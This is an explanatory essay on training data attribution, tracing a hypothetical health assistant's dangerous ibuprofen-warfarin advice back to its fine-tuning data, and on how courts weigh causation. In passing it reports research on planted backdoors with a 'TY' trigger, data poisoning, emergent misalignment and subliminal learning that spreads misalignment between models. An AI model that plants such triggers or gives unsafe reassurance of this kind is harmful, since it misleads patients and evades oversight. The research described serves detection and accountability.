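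Contrasting two similar sentences removes some of this. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) score each training example for two sentences that differ only in the point of interest, then subtract one score from the other. For the patient, the pair could be the reply she received and the same reply with a warning in place of the approval. The contrast was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns they studied but made little difference for facts.

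An investigator can also measure how often the model gives harmful replies. In the earlier swap test, 46 of 200 replies with the original leaflet were harmful, a rate of 23%. Let $r_j$ be 1 if reply $y_j$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The gradient of the rate is then approximately

$$\nabla\gamma \approx \frac{1}{200}\sum_{j=1}^{200}\,(r_j - 0.23)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y_j)$$

where $P(y_j)$ is the probability the model gives to that reply. Each harmful reply counts for +0.77 and each harmless one for −0.23, so features that all the replies share, such as the greeting, largely cancel out. Quirke and colleagues built this method into their software, with an AI judge to score the replies.

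The rate seems the best choice for the but-for test because the swap test compares the same quantity. Which questions to measure it on depends on the legal claim. The rate for the patient's own question is relevant to whether the data caused her injury, while a claim that the assistant was defective might require the rate over many common drug interactions.

### Tests with planted examples

Researchers often test whether attribution works on harmful behaviour by planting bad examples in a dataset and checking whether a method ranks them first. Li and colleagues did this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. In one test they mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones, making a dataset about the size of the health company's. The models fine-tuned on it answered at least 99% of 1,000 new harmful requests, compared with 0.5–11% after fine-tuning on clean data.

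In a second test, Li and colleagues put the letters "TY" in front of 250 prompts to create a backdoor. In a third, the closest to the warfarin case, they mixed 900 ordinary examples with 100 that contained a false fact, such as giving sodium's symbol, Na, for silver. The models repeated the planted errors in 78–87% of test questions.

The table shows how many of the top-ranked examples for Llama 2 (7 billion weights) were planted. The LESS method shortens gradients and adjusts them with the optimiser's running averages.

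| Method | Harmful requests: top 10 | Top 250 | Backdoor: top 10 | Top 250 | False fact about silver: top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 35% |
| LESS | 90% | 24% | 12% | 7% | 36% | 18% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99% | 100% | 99.8% | 99% | 94% |
| Random order | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The ten examples that the influence function ranked highest included fewer harmful ones than a random list would. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the replies. Short replies tend to have larger gradients, so a method that doesn't correct for length can rank an example highly just because its reply is short.

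RepT got its almost perfect results on tests that suit it. Comparing clean and poisoned models proves that the planted examples as a group caused the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that RepT ranked them by their effect, because Li and colleagues didn't retrain the models without the examples it ranked highest. The planted examples also had a lot in common with the test prompts. A text search for "TY" would have found all 250 in the backdoor dataset within seconds, but Li and colleagues didn't include a text search among the six methods they compared with RepT. In a backdoor test of other methods, Nautiyal found that simple similarity of internal activity beat every gradient-based score, because the trigger dominates that activity. The health company's conversations would have no such marker, and most of them would be reassuring whether or not their advice was sound.

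### Removing the top-ranked examples

A harder test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, train again and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. An AI judge scored the model's answers to 44 questions, and about 45% counted as misaligned. They repeated each experiment with 12 random seeds.

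| 20% of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | Little change from 45% |

The scores clearly carry information about which examples matter. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data, the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential gave a rate about 20 points lower. How bad an example looks is an imperfect guide to how much it matters. In another experiment, they mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. The safety classifier was nearly perfect at telling the two apart and EK-FAC was noticeably worse, yet filtering by EK-FAC's scores worked at least as well as filtering by the classifier's.

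The result is less helpful for identifying who is responsible. Removing the 1,180 most influential examples left eight-ninths of the misaligned answers in place, so most would have occurred even without the supplier of those examples. If the whole dataset had been removed, almost none would have occurred. When every part of a dataset is bad, the but-for test may show that the dataset as a whole caused the harm without showing that any single supplier did.

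Such a search can succeed even when nobody planted the behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, describes one case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. During training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 learned to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to find the data responsible, and retraining without that data significantly reduced the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues used a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well.

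A post on the Alignment Forum, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports the opposite for a wider range of behaviours. The experimenters tried AI judges, probes and gradient methods including EK-FAC. These worked in a trial with planted bad advice, but on most behaviours that had arisen naturally, none of them did better than removing documents at random. For instance, removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

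The likely reason is that many of an assistant's habits don't depend on particular examples. Most of them also appeared when the experimenters trained the model on only a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems. The reassuring tone of the clinic's assistant could well be such a habit. In that case, no particular conversations caused it, and the checkpoint comparison, which attributes the tone to the fine-tuning as a whole, may already be as precise as the evidence allows. The results with wrong career advice and toxic conversations suggest that tracing is more likely to work when the harmful material is distinctive.

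*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data selection, toxicity filtering and tracing facts, found that no method was best across all three tasks, and notes that simple alternatives are sometimes good enough. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing data.

### Searching the pretraining data

Tracing an answer to a base model's pretraining data is harder, because there is much more of it and retraining is rarely possible. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore worked with small models in the style of GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, trained a second model without them, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Then they checked whether influence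 functions could find the removed sentences.

For grammar, the share of such sentences in the top ten ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the pattern, even with the best method. For facts, it was at most 35%. Another test used K-FAC to trace facts, such as which city is the capital of France, in a model trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the city and the country, while 66% mentioned just one. An investigator tracing an answer about ibuprofen and warfarin should expect a similar list, with most pages covering only one of the drugs. Some of those pages may have helped to shape the answer, but a court would struggle to see why their publishers should pay for it.

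*STRIDE* (2026) tested pretraining attribution on somewhat larger models, with up to 1.38 billion weights and 18.2 billion tokens of data. It measured how well the scores predicted the effect of training on 256 parts of the data. Word matching reached a correlation of only 0.09 on the largest model. The new method did better than all earlier ones and took 9.9 hours. This is useful progress, but the base model in the warfarin example learned from 15 trillion tokens, about 800 times the largest amount tested in *STRIDE*.

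### Linking scores to suppliers

A ranking of conversations helps the health company recover money only if records show where each conversation came from. During training, Traceprop saves a shortened copy of each example's gradient, which the computer would normally discard, to use for the ranking. It also saves the row numbers and processing steps that show the example's origin. The company can later trace a reply that nobody had foreseen without another pass through the data.

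On a very small model, Traceprop's scores had a correlation of 0.641 with the results of retraining, almost the same as the 0.639 for LogIX, an existing tool. On a language model with 160 million weights, no method's results could be distinguished from noise. Nautiyal suggests that a model gets most of what it needs from pretraining and hardly depends on any single fine-tuning example.

Traceprop can also add up the scores by source, which is closer to the legal question. Nautiyal tested this on tables of loan, bank marketing and criminal justice records. The method ranked the right source first 48% to 67% of the time and beat a simpler calculation on three of the four datasets. The tests used small statistical models and data with clearly separate columns, so they don't show that the method could distinguish one supplier's health conversations from another's.

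Traceprop can export its results as a compliance record for Article 26 of the EU AI Act, although the logs required there don't have to include influence scores. Having the records already available if a dispute arises is a stronger reason to run it than compliance.

### Cost and access

For fine-tuning, cost is a modest obstacle. Li and colleagues timed several methods on a model with 7 billion weights whose fine-tuning had changed only a small set of added weights:

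| Method | 7 billion weights, small added set | 70 billion weights, small added set | 7 billion weights, all fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 20 hours | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
| LESS | 34 minutes | 4.8 hours | 140 hours |
| RepT | 22 minutes | 5 hours | 26 minutes |

Searching the pretraining data would take much longer. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with an influence function, not counting the time spent computing the curvature, and 57 seconds with Vector Filter. If the base model's 15 trillion tokens were split into 1,000-token passages, scoring them all on the same setup would take about 550 years with the influence function and about 27 years with Vector Filter. A large developer could spread the work over thousands of processors, but an injured patient's expert could not and would have to shortlist the data first.

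Checking the scores by retraining can take more computing time than calculating them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for this step alone. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for their whole project, including failed runs.

Access to the weights and training data is usually the bigger problem. The clinic and the patient have neither. The health company has its conversations but perhaps not the finished weights. If the fine-tuning was done on the developer's machines, the developer might be the only company with everything needed for the analysis, and it has an obvious interest in finding that the health company's conversations caused the behaviour. It would also be the only one able to search the pretraining data, which might contain evidence against it.

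Developers investigate their own models this way. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had led Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. But a developer investigating for its own purposes can decide what to publish, and an opponent in a lawsuit would want to repeat the analysis.

Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that a freely available model is a poor stand-in for the model under investigation. When they repeated the calculation on the same model with a different random seed, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Removing the examples ranked highest using another model was also generally less effective than removing those ranked highest using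 the model itself. The patient's expert therefore needs the actual weights, or at least a way to submit questions to an analysis that the developer runs under a court's supervision.

Whoever runs the analysis chooses the method and the behaviour it measures. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make and leave out the negative results from the other methods.

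## Checking whether a data-attribution result can be trusted

Attribution scores imply predictions, so anyone with the model, the data and some computing time can test an expert's ranking of training examples rather than take it on trust. If the health company's expert gives the purchased conversations high scores for the ibuprofen answer, a model trained without those conversations should give that answer less often.

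### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, which comes from the same work as the TRAK method. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define it roughly like this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size (often half of the whole).
2. Train a new model on each subset and measure the behaviour.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. A higher sum predicts more of the behaviour.
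4. Compare the order of the predictions with the order of the results. A rank correlation of 1 means that the orders match, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.
5. Do this for many test inputs and average the correlations.

Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 retrained models. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, makes do with 50.

In this small invented example, the health company's 5,000 conversations are divided into five blocks of 1,000. The company wrote blocks A to D and bought block E. The base model gives the wrong ibuprofen answer 2% of the time, and each block raises or lowers that rate by a fixed number of percentage points. A real investigator would not know the values in the last column.

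| Block | Tool's score | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +14 points |
| B | 2 | +6 points |
| C | 1 | +4 points |
| D | −3 | −3 points |
| E (bought) | 4 | None |

A model trained on all five blocks gives the wrong answer 23% of the time. To test the tool, the investigator trains five more models on three blocks each:

| Blocks used | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Wrong answers | Actual rank |
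|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 11 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| B, C, E | 7 | 2 | 12% | 4 |
| A, B, D | 5 | 3 | 19% | 2 |
| A, C, D | 4 | 4 | 17% | 3 |
| B, C, D | 0 | 5 | 9% | 5 |

With $d$ for the difference between the two ranks and $m$ for the number of models, the score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

The result of 0.7 looks respectable beside the 0.464 that *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports for EK-FAC on GPT-2, even after averaging EK-FAC's scores over ten models. But the tool in the example gave its second-highest score to the purchased block, which has no effect at all. On this evidence, the health company might recover money from a seller whose conversations made no difference. Five models are also too few for a reliable check, since random scores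 would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

### Why a good average may not cover the disputed answer

Using more models would reduce the role of luck, but the score would still measure how well the tool predicts overall, and a tool can score well while being wrong about one block.

Published scores are also averages over many test inputs. An average of 0.46 could mean 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.02 on the rest, and the ibuprofen question could be in either half. A court should therefore ask for the score on that question instead of the average. Once the expert has trained the models, calculating this score requires no further training, because the same models can answer any question.

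Random subsets have a less obvious weakness. If an expert draws 2,500 of the 5,000 conversations at random, almost every draw will contain between 450 and 550 of the seller's 1,000. A claim against the seller requires a comparison with the seller's conversations left out, and no draw comes close to that. Drawing whole blocks, as in the example, would be better.

Adding up scores also discards any effect that examples have only in combination. For instance, a model trained on careless drug advice might rarely repeat it unless it was also trained on examples with a reassuring tone, which might be harmless by themselves. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that one model's predictions for whole subsets of the training data had a correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining. The correlation fell to 0.386 when the same model's predictions were reduced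 to one score per example and added up.

### What the formula assumes

Influence functions are derived by assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many, and retraining may end up at a different one. In 2020, Basu and colleagues reported that influence functions were fragile in deep networks for similar reasons. According to *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023), they found that the estimates became less reliable as models grew, and needed strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) to improve.

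The 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues also identified what influence functions can estimate instead of the result of retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls it a "proximal response", which is roughly how the finished model would adjust if it had to stay close to its present state. The but-for test, by contrast, concerns a model that never saw the data. Nguyen and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments, where influence scores agreed fairly well with the effect of one extra training step on an example but hardly at all with the effect of leaving it out from the beginning.

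Both papers are still worth citing against an expert who applies the basic formula to a large model, but they are out of date as objections to the whole field. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. Methods that follow the training run don't need that assumption either, and MAGIC's correlation of 0.98 on GPT-2 shows how accurate they can be when the run is short and repeatable.

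### Differences between training runs

The starting weights and the order of the data are partly random, so an apparent effect of removing one example may come only from random variation between training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues trained small image classifiers repeatedly, with and without each training image, and calculated a p-value for the effect of each training image on each test image. When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.331 on a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 on a set of 500 photographs, well above the 0.05 threshold that researchers commonly use. These figures come from actually retraining the models, so even a perfect attribution method would have found little detectable effect for most pairs of training and test images.

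When the starting weights were fixed and only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which normally starts from one known base model, but it isn't a guarantee. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image model by training a small set of added weights, again varying only the order, the average for the digits was 0.786.

They found pairs with a stable effect in most of their experiments, though such pairs were rare, and they recommend trusting attribution only for those. The effect itself has to be stable, not just the score. One method, which compares the directions of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003, while actual retraining had 0.331. An expert who ran this method ten times would get much the same ranking each time and could easily mistake that for accuracy. By contrast, *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores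 from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK change considerably when the training data is only reshuffled.

Randomness between runs also lowers the linear datamodeling score. Vary and colleagues use a correction that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

$$\text{measured score} \approx \frac{\text{true score}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

$R$ is the number of runs averaged for each subset. $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance from changing the subset. For an image classifier trained from scratch, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43, so the random seed mattered more than which half of the data the model was trained on. For two fine-tuned language models, the medians were only 0.19 and 0.39.

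| Suppose the true score is 0.8 | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, $\lambda$ = 3.43 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, $\lambda$ = 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

An opponent could therefore make a good method look poor by training on each subset only once. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise directly and matched the accuracy of the usual five-run test with between a half and a fifth as many training runs. For the health company's 200-step fine-tuning, the full test was probably feasible anyway.

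Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the randomness as part of what attribution should predict. They estimate how the spread of outputs over many training runs depends on the data, and note that an example can change the spread without changing the average. This approach suits the civil standard of proof quite well. Leaving out a conversation also changes which others share a batch, so the company might have trained any of a range of models without it, rather than one definite model. A court can only consider the share of those models that would have warned the patient.

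### Errors in methods that follow the training run

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of these methods into three kinds. Some arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the company used. Others come from mathematical approximations, and a small number come from rounding and hardware.

The worst mismatch concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Many attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent, where each change is proportional to the current gradient. Developers nearly always use AdamW, which also carries over part of earlier gradients and adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight. Deng and colleagues rewrote the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with real retraining. The figures are rank correlations:

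| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| The same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

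The correction helps in every case, but the learning rate matters about as much. Larger steps move the weights further from the point where the shortcut is accurate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run, which is one reason for the bias towards late stages. At the highest learning rate for Llama, even the corrected scores explain less than a tenth of the variation in the true ranking. An opposing expert can therefore learn a lot about how reliable the scores are from the optimiser and learning rate in the training record, before running any tests.

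Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. Its ranking of the errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true ranking, although this was measured only on small networks that recognise digits. If the formula works on language models, an expert could use it to attach a warning to each score.

The comparison with retraining is narrower than it sounds, because Deng and colleagues skipped an example at only one step and left the rest of the run unchanged. The health company made three training passes through its conversations, so removing one conversation would change three steps, and removing the seller's whole block would change nearly every step.

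### Images that depend on no single source

Sometimes there may be no individual source to find. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) studies diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Retraining such a model without each image in turn would take far too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built "diffusion ensembles", which average the outputs of many component models, each trained on a different selection of the data. To remove a training image completely, they switched off every component trained on it. They arranged the selections so that at least one remaining component had been trained on each of the other images.

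They then took a generated image, removed each source in turn, and recorded the largest change any removal caused. Across 24 ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the largest change shrank as the training set grew. It also shrank when each source was defined as every picture of one person or every work by one artist. In one ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to a generated picture was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left the picture largely unchanged, so an expert who relied on the resemblance would have named the wrong source.

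"Unattributable" usually means that the image changes little, not that it stays identical. Dai and Gifford looked for identical results in black-and-white digits and found 14 among 3,731. They also checked the trend without ensembles by training 1,282 ordinary models, each on at most 1,024 images. An average of many components may well be less sensitive to one source than a single large model is, and the check used too few images to rule that out for the largest training sets.

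The result also does not cover groups of sources. Dai and Gifford say that attribution to larger parts of the data may still be possible, and that commercial models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, about one time in a million. The health company's seller supplied a fifth of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than one artist among hundreds. The study is more relevant to the 2012 forum post, one page among trillions of tokens. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether language models behave the same way. Dai and Gifford expect that they might, because they suspect repetition in the data is the cause.

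Serrà, Goswami and colleagues wrote in May 2026, in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, that attribution methods for diffusion models were too unreliable for real use, and proposed a better one. If Dai and Gifford are right, better methods won't help attribute single images. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell quoted by MIT, concludes that courts will need other ways to assess copying. Dai and Gifford go further and suggest that the inability to attribute an output seems to refute "access", the element of a copyright claim that concerns whether the defendant could have copied the work. That is doubtful, since a list of training files can prove that a company had an image whether or not the image affected a given output.

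### When the text shows no sign of the behaviour

An investigator will naturally read the top-ranked conversations and judge whether they look capable of causing the answer. Park and colleagues considered this inspection subjective and unreliable, and a later discovery gives more reason to doubt it.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers told a version of GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model only on those numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

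Harmful behaviour can pass between models in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a second model on numbers generated by a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 10% of the second model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. When the training data was instead a misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for the controls.

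The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model or from closely matched ones, and mostly did not appear otherwise. In the warfarin case, it would matter if the seller had used an AI model to write its 1,000 conversations and that model shared a base with the health company's. Every conversation could then read like sound advice and still pass on a careless attitude to risk. The tests for whether one model descends from another could help establish whether the two models are related.

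Researchers dispute how general subliminal learning is. Cloud and colleagues prove that if two models began with the same weights, a small training step on one model's output moves the other towards it, whatever the data. But in their experiments on open models, preferences for some animals did not transfer, for unknown reasons. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. If that is right, an investigator would need to know how the health company fine-tuned its model before considering subliminal learning as an explanation.

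Attribution ought to be useful here because gradients don't depend on whether a human can see the connection. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three open models and three animals for each. It worked well for a Qwen model and dogs, where the 30% of number sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest passed on the full preference. The ranking was noticeably worse with elephants. For whole sequences, EK-FAC's ranking was indistinguishable from chance in three of the nine model-animal combinations. Scoring individual tokens worked better, but an investigator deciding which supplier to pursue needs to rank whole documents.

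### Scores as a target for manipulation

Someone who expects to be paid or sued according to an attribution score has a reason to influence it. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied ten participants who trained a model together without sharing their data, as hospitals might do with patient records. A central server scored each participant's contribution, and the participant with the lowest score tried to raise it without damaging the model.

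Across nine combinations of dataset and model, that participant rose from last place to between second and seventh. In the most successful case, its share of total credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the model's accuracy hardly changed (76.8% before, 77.6% after). In one of the nine cases, however, accuracy fell by more than four points. A standard defence that discards unusual contributions identified the manipulator in at most 2% of rounds, whereas picking a participant at random would have succeeded in 10%.

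Some of the other participants' shares fell as a result, so a manipulated score can harm someone who did nothing wrong. The experiments concern credit, though, and a supplier facing a lawsuit would want a smaller share, not a larger one. They also used scores based on each participant's marginal contribution to accuracy, not influence functions, so they don't show that a seller of conversations could hide its effect as easily. But the results are a good reason not to treat a score as neutral evidence when an interested party supplied the data, ran the training or chose the calculation.

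### What an opposing expert should demand

Suppose the health company's expert reports that the seller's conversations caused the ibuprofen answer. The seller's expert should first ask for a test with known answers. For this test, the health company's expert adds to the training data, say, 50 conversations that wrongly approve another dangerous drug combination and 50 that discuss the same drugs in the same style but give correct advice. After retraining, the method should rank the harmful ones high and the correct ones low. The correct ones are needed because a method that only recognises the topic would rank both sets high. Both experts should also confirm by retraining that the planted conversations had the expected effects. Failing this test should disqualify the method, but passing it is weaker evidence, since several methods that find planted data do badly on behaviour that arose naturally.

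The expert should repeat both the training and the scoring with different random seeds, at least ten if the budget allows, and disclose every result. For example, if the seller's conversations rank first in four of ten runs, the expert should also tell the court about the other six.

A second attribution method is a useful check only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. Nguyen and colleagues found that scores from influence functions and from a simpler comparison of gradients were strongly correlated, but neither tracked the effects of actually retraining the model. Two gradient methods may therefore agree because they share a mistake. A method fitted to the results of retraining on many subsets of the data would be a better check. The expert should also try a simple text search. If it finds the same conversations, the more elaborate method has added little.

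Targeted retraining is the most important check. The expert fine-tunes the model again without the seller's 1,000 conversations and, as a control, fine-tunes it without 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the health company's own data. Each resulting model answers the patient's question 200 times. Suppose the average rate of wrong answers is 23% in the control and 15% without the seller's data, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training runs.

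| Training runs of each kind | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 points | −3 to 19 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 3 to 13 points |

Three runs of each kind aren't enough to show an effect, even though they yield 1,200 answers. An expert who pooled the answers and ignored the differences between runs would report a far narrower interval than the evidence supports. Ten runs of each kind do show an effect. But a fall in the rate of wrong answers from 23% to 15% only guarantees that at least about 35% of the wrong answers depended on the seller's conversations. That isn't enough to show that the wrong answer the patient received more likely than not depended on them.

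*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes another use of retraining, the brittleness test, which counts how many of the top-ranked examples must be removed before a particular prediction flips. If the assistant starts to warn about ibuprofen when retrained without the top 50 conversations, the ranking has identified important ones. If 3,000 must be removed, almost any ranking would have produced the same change.

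When the scores and the targeted retraining disagree, the retraining result should prevail, because retraining measures the effect that the scores only estimate. Retraining the base model this way isn't realistic, and rankings from a smaller model would transfer poorly to it, so a high score for the forum post would remain an unchecked lead.

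## When several stages contributed to the harm

Tests on the assistant may well show that both the health company's conversations and the clinic's prompt made the ibuprofen answer more likely. In that case, neither company can clear itself by blaming the other. However, the test results are easy to misread, especially when someone tries to turn them into percentages of blame.

### What courts count as a cause

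Most courts start with the but-for test. Massachusetts's highest court defended it in a 2021 malpractice case, *Seth Doull & another v. Anna C. Foster & another* (FindLaw). A nurse practitioner had blamed asthma and allergies for the breathlessness of a patient who had blood clots in her lungs and later died of the disease that followed. The jury found the nurse practitioner negligent in missing the clots but decided that this had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already too far advanced for an earlier diagnosis to help. The plaintiffs argued that the but-for test can't work when a harm has several possible causes. The court replied that a harm can have any number of but-for causes.

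The plaintiffs wanted the jury to decide instead whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". American courts adopted this phrase for cases in which the but-for test fails. In the classic example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, so under a strict but-for test nobody would be liable. Courts later applied the phrase to asbestos and other toxic exposures, where it may be impossible to tell which exposures were necessary to cause the harm. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* notes that people came to confuse these two uses.

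The Massachusetts court abandoned the phrase "substantial factor" for most negligence cases. It thought the word "substantial" could lead some jurors to demand too much, and others to skip the question of whether the negligence made any difference. One judge wrote separately that the court should have kept the old test. California, where the ChatGPT cases are pending, still uses the phrase, usually with the proviso that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

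In cases like the two fires, Massachusetts now follows section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that section, each act counts as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Sebok (2024) regards this rule as clarifying the previous Restatement.

Courts treat failures to act differently. Suppose the patient would have been warned only if the health company had connected a drug-interaction database and the clinic had entered her medicines in it, but neither did. Each can argue that she would have gone unwarned even if it had done its part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in English-speaking countries mostly impose no liability when two omissions were each enough to let the harm happen. That seems a poor result for the patient, whose lawyer would do better to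 base the claim on something the companies did, such as releasing an assistant that gives advice about drugs.

English courts also recognise "material contribution" when nobody can say what would have happened without the defendant's wrong. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a man developed Parkinson's disease after working with a toxic solvent. The Court of Appeal held that the test covers indivisible injuries, which a court can't split into parts with separate causes. According to ICLR's report of the case, a wrongdoer who materially contributed to such an injury is liable for the whole of it. Mr Holmes still lost, because the evidence didn't show that the solvent had contributed to his illness.

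One of the judges illustrated the test with a person who has 100 units of a certain kind of nerve cell and falls ill when 70 are gone. A court could easily find a material contribution if the solvent destroyed 35 units, but the answer is less obvious if it destroyed only one. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, objects that even destroying 35 units doesn't establish which contribution triggered the disease. The court left open what happens when several wrongdoers contributed or when the harm would have occurred anyway, which are the situations most likely to arise in an AI supply chain.

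Courts relax the but-for test mainly because nobody can check whether a person would have been harmed without exposure to the solvent. Such exceptions are less necessary when an investigator can rebuild the assistant and rerun the conversation without the prompt.

Attribution methods usually measure a small change in the probability of an answer, while the court has to decide about one answer to one patient. Suppose one sample conversation raises the rate of wrong answers from 22.9% to 23%. The effect is real, but perhaps only one wrong answer in 230 would depend on that conversation, so it would almost certainly fail the but-for test. If a seller supplied 150 such conversations and their effects added up, about 65% of the wrong answers would depend on the seller. The result depends on whether the court considers one conversation or everything the seller supplied.

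### Two causes that work together

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An investigator puts the patient's question 1,000 times to each of four versions of the assistant and counts the harmful answers:

| | Without the clinic's prompt | With the clinic's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Without fine-tuning** | 2 | 6 |
| **With fine-tuning** | 10 | 90 |

This could happen if the fine-tuned model tends to reassure the patient first and mention the danger at the end, and the prompt requires short answers. The tendency or the requirement alone is fairly safe.

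The full assistant gives 88 more harmful answers than the version with neither the fine-tuning nor the prompt. The fine-tuning alone adds 8 and the prompt alone adds 4. The other 76 appear only when both are present, so removing either one prevents all 76. Removing the fine-tuning therefore prevents 84 harmful answers, and removing the prompt prevents 80. These two numbers are not shares of the harm, because their sum, 164, counts the 76 twice.

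The order of adding the components matters just as much. In the order the companies actually worked, the fine-tuning adds 8 and the prompt then adds 80, which makes the clinic look responsible for nearly everything. In the opposite order, the prompt adds 4 and the fine-tuning adds 84.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages over all possible orders:

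$$\text{fine-tuning: } \frac{(10-2)+(90-6)}{2} = 46 \qquad \text{prompt: } \frac{(6-2)+(90-10)}{2} = 42$$

These shares do add up to 88. Each company's share is the harm its component causes alone, plus half of the 76 answers that needed both components.

### Why no formula settles a just share

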